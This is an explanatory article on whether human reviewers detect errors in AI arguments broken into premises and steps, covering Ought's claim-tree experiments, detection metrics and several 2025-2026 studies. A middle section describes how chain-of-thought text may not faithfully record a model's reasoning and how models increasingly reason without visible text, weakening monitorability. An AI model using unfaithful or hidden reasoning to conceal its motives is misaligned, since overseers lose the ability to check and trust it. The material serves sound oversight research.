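# Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI arguments broken into premises, sources and single steps

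## What a reviewer of a decomposed argument has to check

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions that the people asking could not easily answer themselves. Anyone who wants to act on such an answer needs a way to check it. Redoing the work from scratch usually takes a lot of effort. An easier approach is to have the model set out its answer as an argument in small pieces and have a person check the pieces. Whether this works depends on the reviewer as much as on the model, since a reviewer can miss a visible error or reject a sound argument.

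A *decomposed argument* is an answer written as separate premises and short inference steps that lead to a conclusion. A *premise* is a statement that the argument starts from and does not derive. Its *source* is the document, quotation or data field that the answer cites to support it. An *inference step* is one move from premises or earlier steps to a new statement. In *step review*, a reviewer judges the premises and inference steps one at a time, and in some versions each reviewer sees only one step. In *whole-answer review*, one person judges the complete answer at once, with or without its explanation.

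### An invented example

Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether the 2019 redesign of a road junction made the junction safer. (The junction and all its figures are invented.) The system answers that the redesign cut accidents by a third, and gives this argument:

- Premise 1: The junction had 60 accidents in 2018. Source: the police accident table for 2018.
- Premise 2: The junction had 40 accidents in 2020. Source: the police accident table for 2020.
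- Step 1: A fall from 60 to 40 is a fall of one third.
- Step 2: The redesign came between the two years, so the redesign caused the fall.

One possible flaw is in a source. Suppose the figure of 60 in the police table covers the whole district. A reviewer who searches the document for "60" will find it and move on; only someone who reads the row label will see the problem. The arithmetic in step 1 is still correct, but it compares accidents across the district with accidents at the junction. If the junction alone had 35 accidents in 2018, accidents there went up.

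Even if both figures are right, step 2 is still a bad inference, because a fall in accidents does not establish what caused it. Councils are more likely to redesign a junction after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whether or not they build anything. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether "the redesign did it" follows from "accidents fell". Checking the sources again will not reveal the problem.

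The last flaw is that the argument leaves out a fall in traffic in 2020. If 12 million vehicles passed through the junction in 2018 and 8 million in 2020, there were five accidents per million vehicles in both years, and the drop in traffic could explain the whole fall in accidents. The argument has no line about traffic for a reviewer to mark as wrong. This flaw overlaps with the causal one, since the drop in traffic is a good reason to reject step 2. But while a careful reader can doubt step 2 just by reading it, a reviewer has to already know the traffic figures or search for them without any prompt from the argument.

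### The case for small pieces, and the case against

The research organisation Ought tested a form of decomposed argument written by people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some of the claims were true and some false. The expert then built a *claim tree*, with subclaims to support the claim and quotations from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges then saw one step of the tree without the others. A judge at the top of the tree estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming that all the subclaims were true.

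Much of the case for decomposition rests on that "assuming", which lets a judge assess an inference without settling whether the premises are true, so each check is small and needs little context. In the junction example, someone who knows nothing about roads can confirm that 60 to 40 is a fall of one third, while at the same time a colleague reads the police tables and a traffic engineer looks at step 2. A rejection also shows which part of the argument failed. A council that hears "Premise 1 is wrong" knows whether to look for another table or drop the causal claim, which it could not tell from "this answer is wrong". Ought hoped that people with no knowledge of a field would eventually be able to spot-check complex arguments by its experts, and that larger trees would make it possible to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

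The same trees also show how a quotation can make a false claim look true. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which on their own do suggest teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, and the full review makes this fairly clear (one of them is a college graduate), but the evidence is too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Ought put the claim's probability above 0.6 given the quotation alone, and below 0.1 given the quotation and the full text. A judge who sees only the quotation can therefore reasonably answer "probably true" and be wrong about the film.

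Gaps between steps are even harder to see. Another claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, and Ebert's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them connected his excitement to the politics, and he was in fact excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. Together the subclaims look like ample support, and judges overlooked the missing link. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only direct quotations as rebuttals and no sentence could be quoted to show that a link was missing. Overlooking such gaps was among the most common reasons Ought's judges accepted false claims.

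An argument split into numbered pieces may also look as if somebody has already checked it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants model-written reasoning in six formats. Participants preferred the formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into subproblems, but plainer step-by-step text helped them more in finding errors. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and showed high trust but little willingness to verify. The reasoning was short, about four steps on average, and the formats came from prompting methods designed to improve models' answers. None of them is quite a list of sourced premises. The result is still a reason not to treat people's preference for a structured answer as a sign that they can check it.

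How well a reviewer can check a single step therefore depends a lot on how much of its meaning is clear without the rest of the argument. A reviewer who sees only one step can fully understand arithmetic but would miss nearly all the irony in a film review, and causal claims like the one about the junction seem to fall somewhere in between.

### A sound argument and a faithful record

A decomposed argument resembles a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that many language models write before or with their answers. Such text can be *sound*, meaning that its premises are true and its steps follow, without being a *faithful* record of how the model reached its answer. Readers can easily confuse soundness with faithfulness if they take the text as a transcript of the model's thinking.

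An argument can be sound without being faithful to how the system reached its conclusion. The system in the junction example might have arrived at "a third" because a newspaper article in its training data gave that figure, then composed an argument that happens to be sound. A faithful argument can also be unsound, since the text might accurately record bad reasoning. The council needs to know whether the argument is sound. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know whether the system is hiding a motive, or whether it will handle the next question in the same way.

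Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give a neat argument for why readable text need not be a record. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the only thing it carries from one round to the next is the text so far. They compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each reset. Such a person would write down whatever helps the next round, perhaps in a private code, and would leave most of the calculation off the board. Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products:

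42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that extends the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the earlier numbers, but nobody could work out the multiplication it performs by looking at them. Another program could add 10 to each number it writes, subtract 10 when reading it back, and work just as well while displaying 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This conceptual argument shows that intermediate text can serve its purpose without explaining anything, but it doesn't show how often real models behave this way.

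Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had earlier tested whether people can tell which steps of a chain of thought causally influence later ones. Their definition works by deletion. Take a question q and a model's reasoning as a series of sentences s₁, s₂ and so on. To find out whether an earlier sentence s_c influences a later one s_t, delete s_c, keep everything else before s_t, and let the model M write the next sentence again. In symbols, s_c influences s_t if and only if

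M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers switched off the randomness in the model's output, so that a change could only come from the deletion. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, with ratings of 2 or lower or 8 or higher.

The reasoning came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school arithmetic problems that both could solve. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question had a marked target sentence and four marked earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model would have written without the influential sentence.

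Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. Technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. Agreement among participants was also a weak guide, since the most popular choice was right on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half of them picked the same sentence. Participants were correct 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that something in Qwen-3's text led readers to the wrong sentences.

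In one of the study's examples, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model goes on to something else. A reader would naturally pick the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. But the model still writes the target without that restatement, presumably because it can take the 60 metres from the original question. The reader has found a sentence that supports the target, but not the one that led the model to write it. The low scores are therefore evidence that people cannot work out a model's process from its text, at least for easy arithmetic, two models and one influence at a time. They don't show that people are bad at checking arguments, because no participant had to say whether a step was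 valid.

Models can also do a good part of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models managed would take such a student about 6. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that many of the properties that make a system possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

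Other groups see the same trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, found that GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability and no chain of thought. The length of questions that models could answer this way had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood used a much broader set of tests than competition mathematics, so the three-minute and forty-minute figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked the ability to answer without a chain of thought to better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in model architecture. If that is right, the ability will keep growing as models improve, and a chain of thought will become a less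 complete record of what a model did.

A reviewer can check the junction argument without knowing how the model reached its conclusion, for example by looking up whether the police table gives 60 accidents for the junction. The reviewer cannot conclude from a sound argument that the model actually reasoned that way, or that it will do so at the next junction. Studies of whether reviewers catch errors measure how well people judge soundness, by counting how often they flag arguments that contain a flaw and how often they flag arguments that do not.

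## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

To count how often reviewers flag flawed and sound arguments, researchers need to know beforehand what errors each argument contains. They can insert errors into sound arguments, or collect arguments that a model got wrong by itself and pay experts to find the mistakes.

### Planted and natural errors

A *planted error* is a mistake that experimenters put into an argument so that they know where it is. In the junction argument, they might change "a fall of one third" to "a fall of one half". They would then know that a reviewer who marks step 1 is right and one who marks premise 2 is wrong. With a natural error, such as a model using a district figure as if it were the junction's, somebody has to find the mistake before anyone can score a reviewer on it.

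Lim and colleagues compared six reasoning formats. They planted the errors because they needed the same mistake in every format, and a model seldom makes the same mistake six times. They took nine problems with sound reasoning, put one error into each version and checked it by hand. For the three problems that depended on retrieved facts, they found only two formats that allowed a clean edit, so the total was 42 flawed texts.

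Planting also lets researchers compare kinds of error, as in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where readers had most trouble noticing omissions.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used both methods. It covers medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. For mathematics, the language model GPT-4 inserted a mistake into each expert solution, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand and kept 95 of the 187 questions. For science, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and specialists, most of them with PhDs, changed 165 of the 198 drafts. The specialists were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. For programming, GPT-4 put bugs into working code, and the researchers kept the bugs that GPT-4 then failed to find.

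The medical errors are GPT-4's own. It answered 319 exam questions, chosen so that it got about 80% of them wrong, and two clinicians reviewed each answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet the two agreed only 61% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer.

At least two experts went through 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban sentence by sentence. Of the 2,383 sentences about surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 and only one objected to another 479. The researchers reasonably left the 479 out of their scoring, since nobody can say who was right. But reviewers will encounter such sentences in practice, and they are presumably among the hardest to judge.

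Natural errors take more work to collect than planted ones, and experts disagree about them. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes unprompted. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much planted and natural errors can differ even when the planted ones look real. Annotators mistook 164 of 196 AI-written faulty programs for students' work, and rated their errors as more plausible than the students' own. But 68% of the AI-written errors were of two kinds, faulty conditions and mistakes at the boundary of a range. The students' errors were messier, with 28% falling into a leftover category.

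Research on model training also suggests that skill at catching planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models learned to correct planted errors but not the errors they were prone to make themselves. People may carry the skill over better than those models did, but a detection rate for tidy planted errors is still weak evidence about natural ones. It could overstate how often reviewers catch natural errors, or understate it, since a specialist who sets out to deceive may plant errors that are harder to spot than a model's usual mistakes.

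The error's place in the argument also matters. A wrong street name in the junction argument, for example, would not affect the conclusion. *FLAWS* (2025), a test set made from scientific papers, avoids this problem by having a language model list a paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them. The method produced errors for all 623 papers in the set.

### Rejecting an argument for the wrong reason

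A reviewer can reject a flawed argument because of a step that is correct. If a council's reviewer wrongly thinks that a drop from 60 to 40 is not a fall of one third, the council will reject the junction argument and may then change the correct arithmetic but keep the district figure, which is the actual error. *Localization*, naming the step that contains the error, is therefore a separate measure from detection.

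Recchia and colleagues measured both whether reviewers flagged flawed answers and whether they identified the error, mostly with AI models as the reviewers. Of the flawed science solutions, GPT-4o judged 75% to be flawed but identified the error the specialist had inserted in only 41%. So in at least a third of the flawed solutions, it gave the right verdict without identifying that error. Independent clinicians flagged 44% of the flawed medical answers, and their explanations matched the reference clinician's in 34% of the cases scored.

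Some of these mismatches are honest disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong. For the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model o3 both the correct and the flawed science solution, and it picked the same first error as the solution's author 79% of the time. Without that help, the best model they tested reached 69%. A localization score of 70% on this material is therefore close to what a reviewer with the correct solution in hand would get. (A Claude model decided whether two descriptions named the same error, which adds some noise of its own.)

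Some explanations in the programming set give the right verdict on a program for a bad reason. In most of these cases, only one of the two programmers who read the explanation noticed anything wrong. People seem to check less carefully once they agree with the conclusion, and a test that scores only verdicts would not detect this.

### What to compare a decomposed argument with

To test whether decomposing an argument helps reviewers catch errors, researchers need to compare at least three groups of similar reviewers, or *arms*. One sees the answer alone, one sees the answer with an ordinary explanation, and one sees the answer with the same explanation split into premises and steps. If the third group rejects 60% of flawed arguments, researchers need the other two groups' results to tell whether the decomposition helped.

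The answer-only arm measures how well reviewers judge answers using only their own knowledge and guesswork. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included one in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, which asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each arm had 25 people. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

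People who saw the model's full chain of thought accepted 54% of the wrong answers. This doesn't show that the chain of thought caused those mistakes, because people who saw only the answer also accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Seeing the chain of thought did raise acceptance of right answers, from 60% to 75%. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for another group, who saw a one-sided defence of the answer that a model wrote afterwards. That group accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones.

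Including a comparison group that sees an ordinary explanation matters because any explanation might help reviewers catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test along with an AI's answers, 60% of which were right. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only the AI's answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an ordinary AI-written explanation. If a study compared decomposed arguments only with bare answers and found the same 20-point gain, breaking the arguments into parts might have added nothing.

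The gain did not carry over to visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. They were right 37.0% of the time by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. One possible reason is that an explanation of a pattern of shapes is harder to check than one of a written problem, which a reader can compare with the problem line by line. A result about explanations on one task is therefore a poor guide to how they will work on another.

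The decomposed arm is the hardest to build fairly, because splitting an argument tends to change its content. If the decomposed junction argument cites the police tables and the ordinary explanation does not, any difference in results may come from the citations. If the prose version is vague about the causal step that the decomposed one states outright, the two do not contain the same error. Neither Palod's nor Cohen's study had a decomposed arm, so they show the effect of adding an explanation to an answer but not of splitting that explanation into parts.

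### Detection, false alarms and base rates

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed arguments that reviewers mark as flawed. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound arguments that they mark as flawed. Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right. Accuracy depends heavily on the *base rate of errors*, the share of reviewed arguments that are flawed.

Take an invented reviewer who catches 60% of flawed arguments and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones:

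| Share of arguments that are flawed | This reviewer's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Share of this reviewer's rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 10% | 90% | 96% |

In the top row, the reviewer does worse than someone who approves everything without reading it, and about six in seven of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. In the bottom row, rejecting everything without reading it would be worthwhile.

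Real reviewers can also score worse than rejecting every answer would, even when they can clearly tell flawed answers from sound ones to some extent. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws judged 58% of the medical answers correctly. Rejecting every answer would have scored 72%, because 72% of them were flawed. But the clinicians rejected 44% of the flawed answers and only 8% of the sound ones.

Two rates are harder to compare than one number, especially when both go up together. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing tasks of this kind, turns them into a measure of how well reviewers tell flawed from sound and a measure of how readily they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that converts a proportion into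 a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The *sensitivity* d′ is zero for a reviewer who rejects flawed and sound arguments equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The *criterion* c is high for a reviewer who needs a lot of evidence before rejecting, and negative for one who rejects readily. If a reviewer catches every error in a short test, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so two out of two becomes 2.5/3, or 83%.

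Applied to three of Palod's arms, the formulas give these approximate values:

| What people saw | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Chain of thought | 46% | 25% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two arms have the same accuracy, but Palod and colleagues point out that people reached it differently. They credit only the arguments for and against with a real improvement in telling right answers from wrong. But the chain of thought helped about as much by d′. Its readers were more inclined to accept answers, so they made fewer false alarms and missed more errors. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed error does. People judged only about 100 wrong answers per arm, so the 7-point difference in detection is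 about seven judgments.

Other researchers have begun to make the same distinction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI judges, notes that a judge's accuracy can change because it detects errors better or because it has become more inclined to report them, and that these changes need different fixes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the distinction to people using AI advice, who can perform equally well with quite different thresholds for evidence.

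The base rate also affects how suspicious a sensible reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as

β* = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

where V_CR is the value of accepting a sound argument, C_FA the cost of a false alarm, V_H the value of catching an error and C_M the cost of missing one. A reviewer should reject when what they see is more than β* times as likely in a flawed argument as in a sound one. If half the arguments are flawed and the stakes are equal, β* is 1. If one in twenty is flawed, it rises to 19, unless a missed error matters correspondingly more.

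Most of the experiments here sensibly make half or nearly half of the answers wrong, so that there are enough errors to measure detection. But people who see an error in every other answer may learn to expect one. If they were checking a model that is right 95% of the time, they would have reason to become more lenient, and would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Time and confidence

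Review time and confidence both matter, since a review that takes as long as redoing the work is of little use and people act on their confidence, but neither measures whether reviewers caught the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. In Cohen's staged puzzle experiment, confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after people read an explanation, but their accuracy did not change.

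A time limit can also change the result. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws took about half an hour per answer and could search the internet. An experiment that stops reviewers after a few minutes tests only quick checking, so it doesn't show the most that careful reviewers can catch.

### A balanced measure of whether explanations help

If people can easily reject a wrong answer without any explanation, a good score is weak evidence that the explanation helped. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) account for this and the base rate in their measure of *error verifiability*, which is how well a justification enables people to judge whether an answer is correct.

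A judge first sees only the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is correct. This sorts the answers into four cells:

| | Judged correctly from the answer alone | Judged wrongly from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | TP: the judge accepted it | FN: the judge rejected it |
| The answer is wrong | TN: the judge rejected it | FP: the judge accepted it |

A judge then sees the answers with their justifications. For each cell, v is the share of these new verdicts that are correct. In the FN and FP cells, a good justification has to correct an earlier mistake. In the other two, it must avoid causing one. The balanced score is the plain average:

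v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer accepts everything it writes. The reviewer is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Their balanced score is 0.5, the same as they would get on average by flipping a coin.

The score can hide how many errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who scores 0.9 in both right-answer cells and 0.5 in both wrong-answer cells gets 0.7 overall but misses half the errors. A reviewer with the opposite pattern also gets 0.7 but misses only a tenth of them. Anyone using the measure therefore still needs the four separate numbers.

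Zhu and colleagues tried the set-up on 19 university students, using AI answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Ten problems came from each cell, so half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them, with a four-minute limit and no scratch paper or calculator. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% of the time with it.

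This difference is too small to show that explanations hurt accuracy, since each figure rests on 152 judgments and the gap is only four of them. The students had also passed an entry test on judging AI solutions to similar problems and finding the faulty steps, so the researchers had selected people who needed little help. The result suggests that justifications add little for reviewers who can nearly solve the problem themselves. The published human figures cover only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the justifications changed how often reviewers caught errors or raised false alarms.

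### What AI raters found, and how far they can stand in for people

The rest of the study used three small AI models as raters, which made it possible to test answers from seven models on five sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues report that training and scale raise accuracy without making errors easier to spot, but their tables are a little more mixed. For Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, the first round of fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy on school mathematics from 32% to 66% and v_bal from 0.74 to 0.85. Later training raised accuracy to 88%, while v_bal fell slightly to 0.84. The drop was largest for wrong answers that had already fooled the raters once, perhaps because training on people's preferences made bad solutions read as smoothly as good ones.

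The comparison across models supports the same conclusion. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.57, while the much smaller Llama3.1-8B was right 78% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.80. But DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 questions wrong, and half of v_bal depends on those eight. They may also be among the hardest questions, where any explanation would be difficult to check. The pattern is more convincing on the general-knowledge questions, where DeepSeek-V3 made about 33 mistakes and had a v_bal of 0.56.

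In one of the rewriting experiments, a model broke justifications into numbered steps, each with a single calculation, claim or deduction. On school mathematics, this lowered v_bal by 0.02 to 0.05 for all three models whose answers it rewrote. On competition problems, the effects were small and mixed. The instructions also asked the model to make implicit steps explicit, so the content was not quite identical. Even so, the results suggest that numbering the steps may do little by itself.

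Two other methods worked better, and both added information from outside the original answer. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to show where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. In *oracle-rephrase*, a stronger model checks each factual claim, and its objections are written into the text. This raised v_bal on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09, but the gain depends on how good the stronger model's judgments are, because raters see them in the text.

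All these results are about AI raters. To see whether such raters resemble people, the researchers compared them with the 19 students using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With justifications, kappa was 0.50, which means agreeing on about three judgments in four if both raters accept half the answers.

Without justifications, kappa was 0.07 when the AI raters had to reply at once and 0.48 when they could reason first. The first figure is low partly because the researchers used instant AI judgments to choose problems for the four cells, so such judgments had to be wrong on about half the problems.

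A kappa of 0.5 is high enough to use AI raters to screen out unpromising designs before paying people, but too low to treat an AI rater's detection rate as a human one. The comparison also covers only 40 mathematics problems and a group of able students, so it provides no evidence about law or medicine, or about people who are tired or working on material too difficult for them.

### Reading a study of reviewers

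Before relying on a percentage from any study of this kind, a reader should look for four things:

- Who were the reviewers? An entry test, a degree requirement or a payment for accuracy makes them unlike the people who will do the job. In Palod's study, people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of bare answers correctly, and people who said they could not solve it managed 47%.
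- How hard was the task for those people? If they do well from the answer alone, an explanation has little room to help. If they cannot follow the explanation at all, the format hardly matters.
- Did anyone tell them to look for errors, or how many to expect? Halfway through the medical reviews for FindTheFlaws, the clinicians learned that the model was right on only 20% of the questions. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, while agreement among the others did not change.
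- How many trials lie behind each percentage? The margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of judgments, so 100 judgments give about 10 points either way. The count that matters for a detection rate is the number of judgments on flawed arguments. Cohen's 47.5% and 27.5% come from 80 judgments each, made by 20 people, and since one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, the true margin is wider than the formula gives.

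## Judging each step without seeing the rest

Dividing an argument into steps would save the most work if different people could check different steps. An argument with ten thousand steps is too long for any one person to read carefully, but ten thousand people could each check one step if each step makes sense on its own. In *factored evaluation*, each judge reviews one step without seeing the rest. The fullest test of it with people is Ought's experiment on film reviews, published in January 2020.

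### Ought's earlier games

Ought had first tried a more ambitious set of games with album reviews, described in *What we do and why* (2019). A judge had to work out what a critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters of text. Two experts who had read the whole review offered rival answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who faced two rival answers to it under the same limits and could ask further questions. This continued until a judge picked an answer without asking anything.

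These games tended to grow too large to finish. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer to the original question. Ought had hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways to divide questions, but many of their tactics suited only the rules of the game or the album reviews. By late 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

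One suggested fix was to have the experts first write out a complete argument, then let judges check it. The film-review experiment did roughly this. It tested whether people can judge isolated steps, but didn't address the harder problem of having judges decide what the steps should be.

### How the experiment worked

An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or just as confident that it was false, and this rating served as the correct answer. The same expert then built a claim tree in support of the claim, even when it was false, and a second expert added the rebuttal quotations. Each claim came in three versions:

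- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. This made a single step.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotations. One step led from the subclaims to the root claim, and another led from the quotations to each subclaim. Trees at this depth had 4.2 steps on average.

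The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, each a probability from 0% to 100%: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1, and 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. A depth-2 tree therefore took about 32 judgments.

The researchers used two settings to turn these probabilities into a verdict. The first was a percentile, which determined how much weight the most doubtful judges got. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The second was a threshold that this value had to exceed for the step to pass. Under the *weakest-link rule*, a tree passed only if every step passed.

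### The results, and how much they depend on the settings

Judges could not guess the answers from the claims alone. At depth 0, they gave both true and false claims a median probability of 50%, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of the 51 trees in the full set.

To compare the depths, the researchers chose the percentile and threshold separately for each one, after seeing the data. They looked for the settings that gave the highest *recall* (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping *precision* (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

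| | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The first two rows add up to 51 trees and the third to 49.)

At depth 2, the method rejected 96% of the false claims but also 58% of the true ones. The rates were this high because the researchers used the 1st percentile of the judges' answers, which is almost the same as the lowest answer when each step has only seven or eight judges. The threshold was 23%, so one judge who put one step well below that was enough to reject a tree, whatever the other thirty or so judgments were.

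The depth-0 row roughly shows how much the fitting alone contributed. Those judges had no evidence and were guessing, yet the best settings gave an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Other settings for depth 2 give quite different results. The table below gives Ought's published figures as rejection rates and adds d′, which measures how well reviewers tell flawed claims from sound ones.

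| Percentile | Threshold | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 96% | 58% | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 25th | 25% | 36% | 4% | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 25th | 50% | 68% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 75% | 84% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.3 |

The two settings with low thresholds do much better than the other two. This may be because strong doubt was more informative than mild doubt. When a judge found a step very implausible, there was often something wrong with the claim, but an answer of 50% or 60% revealed little. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on most steps their average was above 50% even when the claim was false. But this pattern comes from the same 49 trees as the other results, so someone would need to choose a low threshold in advance and test it on new trees before relying on it.

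### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

Ought studied the mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims that passed (one more than its accuracy figures imply) and twelve true claims that failed. A tree could have several reasons for its mistake.

| Mistake | Reason | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9) | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
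| | A single step was too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12) | The evidence was indirect or ambiguous, and hard to fit in a small tree | 6 |
| | The claim was not clearly true | 5 |
| | The tree gave unclear evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was vague or badly defined | 3 |
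| | A subclaim was too specific | 3 |

The judge could mistake the film's "slumming brats" for high-school activists because the quoted words had lost their context. A quotation of about 300 characters would have corrected some misreadings of this kind, but a rebuttal had room for only 200. For others, the clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no single quotation would have been enough. The judge made no mistake in reasoning about the film, and more care would not have helped, because the deciding words were in a part of the review that the judge could not see.

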